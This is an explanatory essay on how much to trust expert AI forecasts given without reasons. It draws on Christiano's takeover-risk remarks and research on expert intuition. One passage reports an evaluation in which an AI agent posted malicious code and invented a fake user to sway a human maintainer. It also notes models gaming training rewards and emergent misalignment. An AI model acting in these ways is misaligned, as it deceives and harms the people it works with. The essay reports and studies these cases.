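# How much to defer to expert intuitions about AI futures that come without reasons

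## What a forecast without reasons is and what can lie behind it

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) often state when they expect it to outperform people, how quickly it will improve after that, and how likely it is to end in disaster. An *unexplained forecast* is a statement of this kind that comes without reasons a listener could check. Surveys collect many such forecasts at once. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) summarises the largest survey of AI researchers so far, in which 2,778 people who had published at leading venues gave answers in 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Readers learn from these percentages what researchers expect, but very little about why. Other forecasts come from one well-known person giving a talk, and listeners then have to decide how much weight to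 give that person's word.

### Christiano's remark

In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto, at the invitation of the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. He began the first lecture, on 9 November (AI Safety Foundation, *AI alignment*, 2026), by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals control Earth as humans do now, and a person who tried to stop them would fare no better than a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted by the journalist Wells in *Driverless*, 2026). He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible.

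He did give a reason for worrying. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that his concern was that training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping, and that models are learning to game the scoring. His example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public repository, then invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable.

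That mechanism explains how a capable AI could come to act against people. It does not explain "three years", because the same flaw in training would exist if very capable AI were thirty years off. Nor does it explain why the risk is a half rather than a twentieth. Christiano was open about this on the second night, when he told the audience that by "high" he did not mean he had "some model that spits out a particular number" (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

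A week later, Christiano said more about the date in an interview published by Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He put the chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year at about a third if nobody slows down. He called the risk of takeover over the same year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. His reason was that AI is doing more and more of the work of developing AI, so the labour going into AI research could grow very fast (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he cited as evidence hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI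 models.

A listener can at least check these figures against one another. A constant yearly risk that adds up to one half over three years is about 21% a year, which fits "significantly more than 10%". If a takeover within the year requires superintelligence first, then a one-third chance of superintelligence and a more than 10% chance of takeover imply that superintelligence, once built, would take over more than 30% of the time. The figures are consistent, but so are much lower ones, such as a one-in-thirty chance of superintelligence and a one-in-a-hundred chance of takeover. Christiano explained the mechanism and partly explained the date, but left the level of risk as a judgement.

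### The basic terms

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. For example, the AI researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The stated level matters because people who talk about timelines often have different events in mind, so two experts with "short timelines" may agree on very little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several such events, including when AI takes over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and visible takeover.

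*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far surpassing them, or the speed of that change. Someone who expects AI to match experts in January 2030 and far surpass them by July expects a six-month takeoff. Either a fast or a slow takeoff can follow an early or a late timeline.

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Erdil discussed with Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, whether a rapid burst of AI-driven AI progress would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's credence was around 20% and Kokotajlo's was above 50%.

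*Deference* means moving one's credence towards an expert's because the expert holds it. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) wrote that Christiano's interview contributed to a revision of his own timelines that he had already begun. He noted that Christiano is among the most respected researchers in AI safety and once headed AI safety at a US government institute, so his words "carry considerable weight". Häggström also went through Christiano's arguments, so only the part of his shift that came from who was speaking counts as deference.

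An *independent impression* is what a person would believe on their own evidence, before adjusting for the opinions of others, and an *all-things-considered view* is what they believe after adjusting. Suppose a listener's independent impression, based on her own reading, is that a takeover within three years has a 5% chance. She then hears Christiano, decides that he probably sees something she does not, and settles on 15% as her all-things-considered view. If she tells a friend "15%", the friend may count her and Christiano as two separate voices, although 10 of her 15 percentage points come from deferring to him.

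### Five things that can lie behind the number

An expert who gives a forecast without reasons may have reached it in at least five ways, and most forecasts combine several of them.

Some experts recognise a situation through what philosophers and psychologists call *tacit knowledge*, which guides their judgement even though they cannot put it into words. Part of Christiano's opening remark is an intuition of this kind. He said that recent months had alarmed people who follow the field closely and had brought "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". Skilled intuition is based on recognition, and it deserves trust when a person has made many similar judgements and soon found out how each one turned out. An engineer who has watched hundreds of training runs may well sense that the next one is about to fail. Nobody has watched an AI takeover, so a feeling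 that one is near has to draw on other experience.

Some experts could explain their forecasts but are not allowed to, because the evidence is confidential. Christiano said in Toronto that the evidence needed to forecast the next few months is "closely held proprietary information" inside the AI companies. Three METR researchers reviewed such evidence at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports their conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted some of the material before publication. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, but he gave his interview as a private citizen, and his audience cannot tell how much of his alarm, if any, comes from what he has seen there. A forecast based on confidential evidence deserves more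 weight when the listener knows that the expert had access to the evidence, that it bears on the question, and that someone without a stake in the answer has also seen it.

Often the expert has reasons but left them out for lack of time or because the audience was general. In February 2023, for example, Christiano had given other researchers a talk on how badly aimed training could lead to loss of control, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023). He invited them to object as he went along. When a forecast comes without reasons, the remedy is to ask for them. For the forecast to be trustworthy, the expert must be able to give reasons on request, and they must be the ones that produced the number, not a defence put together afterwards. They must also support the claim at issue. A talk from early 2023 can support a claim about the mechanism, but not a date that depends on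 what happened in the autumn of 2026.

A forecast without reasons may also reflect opinions that experts have absorbed from one another. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* says that short timelines "swept the AI world" after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024, that the mood reversed in the second half of 2025, and that many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent explosion of progress in early 2026. It also says that AI grew a little more useful every month throughout this period. New models are evidence, so some of the movement was reasonable, but such large swings during steady progress suggest that people were also listening to each other. A forecaster who has absorbed the view of a well-informed group may still be accurate, but a listener who treats the members' forecasts as independent will count the same view many times. Experts can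 prevent this by separately reporting their independent impressions and naming the evidence behind them. The evidence matters because even people who never speak to each other may be reacting to the same document. Mowshowitz, for example, treats both Christiano's new predictions and a sharp revision by the AI Futures Project as responses to the METR report.

Finally, a forecast may reflect what the expert hopes for or stands to gain. The head of an AI company who predicts rapid progress is also speaking to investors, and a researcher who longs for the cures that AI might find may expect them too soon. An interest is a reason for suspicion, but it is a poor guide to whether the forecast is wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic,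 while nearly everyone else had expected too little. Anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well. A listener can correct for a bias if its direction and size are known. It also helps when the forecast goes against the expert's interest. Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member, argued that AI developers should for now stop improving their training algorithms, which does not promote OpenAI's business. But he also runs a nonprofit whose work matters more the greater the danger is, and neither fact is much evidence of whether he is right.

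### Forecasts that are partly explained

Forecasters sometimes build a model, a set of equations that turns assumptions about AI research into a date. Anyone can inspect the model and run it again, but it may still leave part of the forecast unexplained, because somebody has to choose its input values, and no measurement exists for some of them.

A deliberately simple model shows what follows. Let *R* be the amount of progress that still separates today's AI from AI that can take over AI research, counted in years at the old pace. Let *s* be the current pace as a multiple of the old one. The time remaining is then

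$$T = \frac{R}{s}.$$

METR's estimate puts *s* at about 2, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. There is no comparable estimate of *R*, because the progress it measures hasn't happened yet. One expert may feel that two years' worth of old-style progress is left, and another that eight years' worth is left. The table gives *T* in years.

| Progress still needed (*R*), by judgement | Pace 1.3 times the old | Pace 2 times the old | Pace 3 times the old |
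|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years' worth | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 years' worth | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 8 years' worth | 6.2 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

At METR's central estimate, the answer is one year or four, depending only on the judgement about *R*. A listener who accepts the algebra still has to decide how much to trust the person who picked *R*, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

A more realistic model would let the pace keep rising as AI takes on more of the research. If the pace grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, the time remaining becomes

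$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gR}{s}\right).$$

With four years' worth of progress left at the old pace and a starting pace twice as fast, *T* is 2 years if the pace stays constant, about 1.3 if it doubles every year, and just under 1 if it doubles every six months. So *g* also matters, and it concerns the future. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but a person again has to judge whether one will appear next year.

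A model still helps because it confines the expert's judgement to a few places where a listener can see it, substitute a different value, and check whether the conclusion still holds. Christiano's interview did a little of this by separating the chance of superintelligence from the chance of takeover. A listener who shares his worry about training but thinks a third is far too high for superintelligence within a year knows which number to change.

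### How far a listener should move

How far a listener's credence should move on learning that an expert holds one of these views is a separate question from whether the expert is justified in holding it. The listener can have good reason to update even if the expert's view is unjustified, or little reason to update even if it is justified.

Suppose a researcher has seen a company's unreleased results, and that evidence fully justifies her 60% credence in superintelligence by 2028. A listener who can't distinguish her from ten others with similar titles, whose forecasts range from 5% to 95%, still has little reason to move to 60%. Now suppose another researcher at the same company never saw the results and became gloomy only because everyone at lunch was gloomy. That is a bad reason, but if the results caused the gloom at lunch, a listener who knows how the company works can learn something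 from his mood.

How far a listener should move also depends on what they already know. Mowshowitz complained that many people revised their timelines after the METR report even though Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. Someone who had already believed the companies had less to learn from METR's agreement, apart from the reassurance that outsiders had looked into it. Sometimes the listener should move down, as when someone who starts at 40% comes to trust an expert's forecast of 10%.

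Some decisions don't require a precise probability. Christiano told the audience at the end of his second lecture that whether they put the probability at "50% or 5% or 90%", a takeover was plausible enough to prepare for. Henry agrees with preparing, but adds that how much to put into it should depend on the odds. So should decisions about demanding measures such as the pause in algorithmic work that Christiano recommends, which may seem a small sacrifice to someone who puts the probability of a takeover at 50% and a much larger one to someone who puts it at half a percent.

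## How reliable intuition is acquired

An expert who cannot explain a forecast may still be recognising something that experience has taught her to see. For a long time, two groups of psychologists who studied this kind of skill reached opposite conclusions. One group, which included Gary Klein, interviewed firefighters, nurses and naval officers and was impressed by their judgement. The other, which included Daniel Kahneman, compared professionals' judgements with simple formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein worked out when each group is right, and were surprised by how little they disagreed.

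### Fire commanders who did not compare options

*Naturalistic decision making* is the study of how experienced people decide in their ordinary working conditions, where time is short, goals are vague and mistakes have serious consequences. It grew out of a project for the US Army, reported in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988). The researchers interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult or unusual incident, and the interviewers then drew up a timeline and looked for moments when the officer could have acted differently. They found 156 of these decision points in 32 incidents.

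The officers compared options at only 18 of the 156 decision points, although the researchers had expected commanders under time pressure to narrow the choice to two options and compare those. At 11 more, the situation was unfamiliar and they had to invent a response. At the remaining 127, they recognised a familiar kind of situation and responded in the usual way. They made 78% of the decisions in less than a minute, and many of them denied having decided anything. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, the first fire chief Klein interviewed warned him, "I don't make decisions." Officers often saw that there had been a choice only after the interviewers suggested something a foolish novice might have tried.

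Recognition served the officers well enough in familiar kinds of fire, but much less in one at an oil pumping station. That fire burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with. They had to compare or invent options at 12 of its 22 decision points, against 17 of 134 in all the other incidents.

Klein and his colleagues studied how commanders decide but did not assess whether the decisions were correct, though they found errors of judgement in some incidents. They relied on the commanders' memories, interviewed no beginners for comparison, and did not formally check that two people would classify the same decision in the same way.

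### From cue to action

Klein's team turned these findings into the *recognition-primed decision model*. A commander notices cues, such as the colour of smoke or the sponginess of a roof underfoot, that match a pattern he has learned from earlier fires, usually too many to remember separately. He recognises the pattern and so knows what he should be trying to achieve, what is likely to happen next, and what people normally do about it. He then imagines carrying out that one option. If he sees no problem, he gives the order. If he sees one, he adjusts the plan, and if he can't fix it, he moves on to the next plan that comes to mind.

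A rescue from a highway overpass shows the whole sequence. A semi-conscious woman had jumped and was hanging face down on the supports of a road sign, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens at the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger both her and his crew, while fastening it from behind would strain her back. He then thought of a rescue strap, which had the same drawback, and of other ways to use the strap, which were too complicated to explain to the crew. Finally he remembered the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. It fastens from behind with one buckle, so he called for it. He had considered four options in under a minute without comparing any two of them.

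The belt was a poor choice. It was made to fit a sturdy firefighter in a thick coat, so the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have used a simple rope. Taking the first option that seems to work is quick, but a person who does so may miss a better one that is no longer part of the usual pattern.

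Patterns also create expectations, and experts notice when something violates them. In another incident, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the center of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have had, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", while Klein and his colleagues think he was reacting to the mismatch between the heat, the quiet and the weak effect of the water. He was right to sense danger, but he didn't know that there was a fire below him, let alone when the floor would collapse.

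### Knowing more than one can say

Herbert Simon held that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back a memory that contains the answer. In this view, a chess master who sees a good move at once is doing the same sort of thing as a child recognising a dog. Simon and his colleague William Chase estimated that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn.

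The child's knowledge is tacit. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), a book about such knowledge, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". We recognise a friend's face among a thousand others, but usually cannot describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. By Simon's definition, though, a cue must have prompted any skilled judgement, so a sceptic can ask what the cue was, and a patient researcher should be able to find it.

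Kahneman and Klein recount a study of nurses in neonatal intensive care that Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter published in 1993. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not describe how. The researchers took them step by step through particular babies they had cared for and recovered a range of cues and patterns. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so the nurses could hardly have learned them from general textbooks. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the cues with nurses at a different hospital and made them into a training programme for newcomers.

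*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used the same kind of interview to study how nurses recognise a dangerous bowel disease in premature babies. Textbooks listed the signs without separating early from late ones, but nurses paid attention to combinations of signs. One or two early digestive signs, such as a swelling belly, made them watchful. Two or more of these with signs of infection, such as a change of colour or activity, usually made them call a doctor. A hard or discoloured abdomen meant the baby needed help immediately.

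Militello had also expected the experts to differ from the less experienced nurses, but she found few differences. The 14 experts had worked in neonatal intensive care for ten years on average, and the five less experienced nurses for two. She suggested that two years might be enough to learn this task. With only five nurses in the second group, she could easily have missed a difference. Still, the result is a reason not to infer skill from the length of a career, since people may learn what they can from a task quite early.

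Interviews like these show what experienced nurses notice, but not how often their hunches are right. Militello asked for successes and for cases in which a nurse had wrongly suspected the disease or missed it, but a handful of remembered cases can't provide an error rate.

### When formulas beat professionals

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predictions were about such things as academic success, recidivism and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the professionals had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case. Meehl thought one reason was that the professionals neglected base rates. A clinician absorbed in one patient's story tends to forget how rarely the outcome occurs among patients in general.

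In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The 861 patients had all been diagnosed independently of these clinicians. Goldberg calculated how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, and used the weights to build a formula that imitated that clinician. On new cases, almost every formula did better than the clinician it imitated.

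This seems impossible at first, since the formula contains nothing that Goldberg did not get from the clinician. The explanation is that people are inconsistent, and the formula isn't. Let *J* be the clinician's judgement, *M* the judgement her own usual weights would produce, and *Y* the patient's true condition. If her departures from her usual weights are random, so that they have nothing to do with *M* or *Y*, then the correlations between the three obey

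$$r_{JY} = r_{MY} \times r_{JM}.$$

Suppose the formula's judgements correlate 0.5 with the truth and the clinician's correlate 0.8 with the formula's. If her departures from the formula are random, her judgements will correlate only 0.4 with the truth. She could beat the formula if her departures reflected insight, such as spotting a telling combination of scores that the formula treats separately. Goldberg's clinicians evidently lost more through inconsistency than they gained from such insights. Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth later combined many studies of this kind and found the same effect widely.

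The largest comparison that Kahneman and Klein cite, by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, covered 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine.

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formula more accurate | 63 |
| No difference | 65 |
| Clinicians more accurate | 8 |

The formulas did much better than clinicians on tasks including predicting suicide attempts and diagnosing throat infections. But clinicians did at least about as well as the formulas in more than half of the studies, so this result doesn't prove that experts are useless. It still counts against clinical intuition, because formulas are inexpensive to use and clinicians rarely beat them, despite years of training.

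Kahneman and Klein attribute the clinicians' errors to the lack of strong cues in these studies, not to stupidity. The formulas were often wrong too, but a formula can extract some information from weak cues because it applies them the same way every time. When a strong, simple cue exists, people will generally find it if they get enough experience and quick feedback.

### What it takes to learn an intuition

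Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition becomes skilled only under two conditions. One is a *valid environment*, in which observable cues are stably related to later events or to the results of people's actions. For example, a burning building probably shows signs that it is about to collapse. Experience probably can't teach anyone to predict from public signs that a share price is about to rise, because traders who saw such a sign would buy at once and the price would already have gone up.

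The other condition is an adequate opportunity to learn, which means prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. How much practice people need depends on the task. Chess masters practice for about 10,000 hours, while a child learns to tell dogs from cats after seeing far fewer than 10,000 animals. Talent matters too, so meeting both conditions makes skill possible but doesn't guarantee it for everyone.

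An environment can be valid even when individual outcomes are hard to predict. A good poker player loses many hands, but she can learn which bets are favourable, and over time she wins more than a bad player. Skill can't develop when cues have no usable relation to outcomes. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts close to this extreme. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected such forecasts for about 15 years and found that highly educated specialists were no more accurate than untrained people who read newspapers.

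An outsider can check both conditions even when the expert can't explain her intuition, whether it is about a newborn or the speed of an AI takeoff.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman learned in the 1950s not to treat an expert's confidence as a sign that her intuition is reliable. He was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and after watching and interviewing a candidate he felt that he knew the man and could predict how he would do in combat. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Kahneman accepted the statistics but still felt just as certain about each new candidate. He called this the *illusion of validity*.

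People who lack skill still have intuitions, and to them these feel the same as skilled ones. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate, who could read fluently at four. Asked to guess her average grade, most people immediately think of one about as impressive as her early reading. They have answered an easier question, how precocious Julie was, and turned the answer into a grade. Early reading is only weakly related to university grades, so the best guess would be much closer to average.

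People's confidence in a judgement depends largely on whether their evidence is consistent, and evidence can be consistent because it repeats the same information. Their confidence will still make them sound convincing to others. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that people who reach the top of large companies are good at making others trust their judgement, whether or not it is well founded.

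Klein had seen more professionals who know their limits. Weather forecasters and engineers, for instance, often refuse to judge matters outside their speciality and name a colleague who knows better. They use standard methods, get clear feedback, and face direct consequences for their errors. These conditions make their confidence more informative, but a listener has to know about them before relying on that confidence.

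### Skilled at one task and not at the next

James Shanteau's review *Competence in experts* (1992) had already compared professions. He argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different professions. Psychologists interested in thinking had studied fields such as physics, while those interested in decisions had studied people who predict human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists of professions.

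| Performance of experienced professionals | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
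| Good at some tasks and poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Most of the good performers judge things that behave regularly, and they can find out whether they were right, whereas most of the poor performers predict what people will do. Shanteau also thought it helps if the thing being judged stays still, but that can't be essential, because test pilots are among the good performers and firefighters judge fires that move.

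Kahneman and Klein suspect that the bottom row describes most professions. They call this *fractionated expertise*, real skill at some of a profession's tasks but little at others that look similar. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at sensing fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may correctly judge that a firm will do well but wrongly infer that its shares are cheap. Shanteau and Dalgleish later argued, in *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010), for assessing experts by their specific tasks rather than by general traits.

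Feedback explains much of the pattern. Many professionals soon find out whether their short-term judgements were right, and become justifiably confident in them. They carry that confidence over to their long-term judgements, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. Neither they nor their listeners can easily see where the skill stops, because the professionals are still talking about the same subject and sound just as knowledgeable.

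### Environments that teach the wrong lesson

Feedback can also be quick and clear but misleading. Hogarth calls such environments *wicked*. His best example, taken from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with his fingers. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them, and the typhoid they soon developed seemed to confirm his intuition.

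This doctor made many predictions and learned the results soon, but he was nearly always right because his predictions caused the outcomes. His record would still have made him look like a superb diagnostician. A milder version of this problem occurs when a person's decisions determine which outcomes they see. An employer who rejects every nervous applicant never finds out whether any of them would have done well, and if most of the people he hires do well, he may conclude that he is a good judge of applicants. So a good record supports an expert's intuition only if the outcomes would have been the same without the expert's involvement and the record includes the cases she turned away.

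### Testing the conditions

Hoops, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How good is our diagnostic intuition?*, tested an intuition much like that of the neonatal nurses. Whenever staff in a children's intensive care unit ordered a blood culture for suspected sepsis, the researchers asked nurses and doctors to predict the result. They collected 398 predictions about 135 cultures, 20 of which were positive.

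When a culture was positive, the clinicians had predicted it 82% of the time. Their intuition carried information. About 13% of all predictions concerned a culture that was in fact positive, but the figure was 28% when the clinician had predicted "positive" and under 4% when the clinician had predicted "negative". Overall, the clinicians were right in 71% of cases, while writing "negative" on every form would have been right in 87%. But that would also have missed every infected child, so the clinicians' false alarms may well have been worth it.

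This is a more modest skill than the nurse study might suggest, although the two studies are not directly comparable. Hoops and colleagues studied older children, and only those whom staff already suspected of having sepsis, which leaves out the easy cases. Their clinicians also knew many laboratory results, and team members wrote their predictions on one form, where they could influence each other. The researchers found no evidence that senior doctors did better than nurses, but with about ten infections per group they could not have detected a small difference. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Sepsis Care Pathways*, a set of interviews from 2025, clinicians mentioned clinical intuition more often than anything else as a help in recognising sepsis. This is evidence that they trust their intuition, but not that it is accurate, because a hunch that came true is easier to remember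 than one of the many false alarms.

Kahneman and Klein infer that long-term politics is unpredictable largely from the fact that experts failed to predict it. If failure is the evidence that an environment lacks validity, and lack of validity then explains the failure, no failure could count against the theory. To avoid this circle, somebody has to measure validity independently, for instance by checking whether a formula can find usable cues. The two conditions may also be necessary but not sufficient. In one of Kahneman and Klein's own examples, baseball scouts watched thousands of players and could follow their careers, but many were swayed by a player's looks and did not learn to use the variables that mattered.

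Researchers also have to decide who counts as an expert. Those in the naturalistic tradition often rely on the opinions of a person's colleagues, as Militello did when she let nurse managers nominate her experts. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn against defining expertise by reputation or by a style of reasoning, and their own definition includes reproducible superior performance. A firefighter's reputation probably reflects results, because colleagues see how the fires turn out, but reputation may reflect little more than confidence in fields where nobody sees results.

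Klein and Kahneman did not settle how much to trust intuition in environments that are only partly regular. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Klein said that most business decisions fall in this range and that executives should listen to their intuitions there, provided they then deliberately look for ways those intuitions could be wrong. Kahneman was warier. He would trust a surgeon who has done the same operation many times, but would put much less trust in an expert facing a unique or nearly unique problem.

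## Whether AI research teaches people to foresee a takeoff

AI researchers get much more feedback than most people who talk about the future. They can start an experiment in the morning and sometimes have the result by evening. Whether this practice helps them foresee a takeoff depends on how closely the tasks they practise resemble forecasting one.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, listed ten pairs of task properties, drawing partly on work by Shanteau and by Kahneman and Klein. In each pair, one property is associated with good expert performance and the other with poor performance. They used the list to judge forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. The right-hand column below applies it to forecasts of how a takeoff will go.

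| Favours good performance | Favours poor performance | A takeoff forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Static stimuli | Changing stimuli | Poor: methods and hardware change within months |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour | Mixed: it concerns machines, but also companies and governments |
| Experts agree on stimuli | Experts disagree on stimuli | Poor: experts dispute which measurements matter |
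| More predictable problem | Less predictable problem | Mixed: some trends run smoothly for years and then bend |
| Some errors expected | Few errors expected | Good: nobody expects an exact date |
| Repetitive task | Unique task | Poor: new models come out often, but a takeoff happens once |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable | Poor for the whole forecast, better for some parts |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only | Mixed: models exist, but people have to guess some inputs |
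| Decomposable problem | Problem not decomposable | Mixed: it has parts, but they affect one another |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare | Mixed: forecasting models exist, but nobody has tested one on a takeoff |

A takeoff forecast clearly does well in only one row. Armstrong and Sotala likewise found only one unambiguous advantage for timeline forecasts, the tolerance for error. Adding up the rows would be a mistake, because the list comes from comparing professions that differ in many ways at once, and nobody knows how much each property matters. Armstrong and Sotala treat feedback as one of the most important properties.

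They also point out that experts can improve their forecasts by splitting a problem up and practising on related tasks that do give feedback. People can often predict how long the "grind" parts will take, meaning work that mainly needs time and money, because they have seen similar projects finish. They are much worse at predicting when someone will have a new idea. So an expert who forecasts a takeoff by adding up the remaining work also needs a reason to think that no new ideas are required.

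### Five judgements inside one forecast

Someone who expects a six-month takeoff has made at least five judgements, whether or not she thought about them separately.

| Judgement | When the answer comes | What makes it hard to learn from | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an experiment will work | Hours to weeks | A failure may be a bug, and people mostly run experiments they believe in | Good |
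| What next year's models will do | Months | Tests become too easy, and companies keep some models private | Fair |
| How much AI speeds up research | Months, if at all | Nobody sees the same work done without AI | Poor |
| Whether the speed-up feeds on itself | It may have begun to come in late 2025 | Several possible causes changed together | Barely begun |
| What happens beyond human level | Not yet | There is no case to learn from | None |

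Skill at one of these judgements improves the forecast only a little if the others remain guesses. Suppose the length of a takeoff depends on three factors multiplied together, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Then a takeoff forecast to last six months could last anywhere from three weeks to four years. An expert who could estimate one factor perfectly would only narrow that range to between six weeks and two years.

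The second row shows how even fairly good feedback can become less informative over time. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best software time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that a model released in February already scored about 12 hours, and that by early March she expected more than 100 hours by December. Within seven weeks she had learned that her forecast was too low, but she could not learn by how much, because METR had few tasks that were hard enough, and the 95% interval around the 12 hours ran from 5 to 66. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model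 capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

### Predicting experiments

The studies that have tested AI researchers' intuition about experiments found less skill than one might expect. If researchers have a trained intuition about anything, it should be about experiments, because they run many. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August.

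Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave experts in language processing pairs of research ideas with the same goal and asked which had done better on standard benchmarks. The experts were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as they would have been by guessing. A language model that the researchers had trained on past results and given access to a paper search was right 64.4% of the time on the same pairs. This resembles older comparisons between clinicians and formulas, except that here the experts showed no measurable skill. The test was small, so it could have missed a modest skill, and the experts were judging strangers' ideas from short descriptions. A researcher who has worked on one system for years may do better on that system.

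In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, written by either a person or an AI. Reviewers had scored the ideas beforehand, and reviewers then scored the finished work without knowing where each idea came from. The AI's ideas had scored higher than the human ones at first, but their scores fell much more after researchers carried them out. Reviewers' scores are an imperfect measure of success, but the experts had evidently been impressed by something in the AI's ideas that did not hold up in experiments.

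Researchers have also failed to foresee some important results. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues (2025) found, in *Emergent Misalignment*, that a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and to say that AI should enslave humans. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list of possible findings with the real ones mixed in, and the researchers rated the real ones as very surprising. One such case can't give an error rate, since people write papers about surprises, but it shows that experienced people can lack any useful intuition about a new kind of experiment.

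A researcher's daily experience may also make her look more skilled than she is, because she mostly runs experiments she expects to work and seldom finds out whether the ideas she dismissed were good. And most experiments are small, while the results that matter for a takeoff come from the largest training runs, which take months and happen a few times a year. Some methods work only at large scale, and others help small models but not big ones.

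The claim that researchers can foresee experimental results is plausible for their own narrow area but unproven beyond it. A company could easily settle the matter by having researchers write down a probability for the result before each run.

### Judging how much AI helps

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) tested whether people who use AI can tell how much it speeds them up. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for about five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task.

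The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

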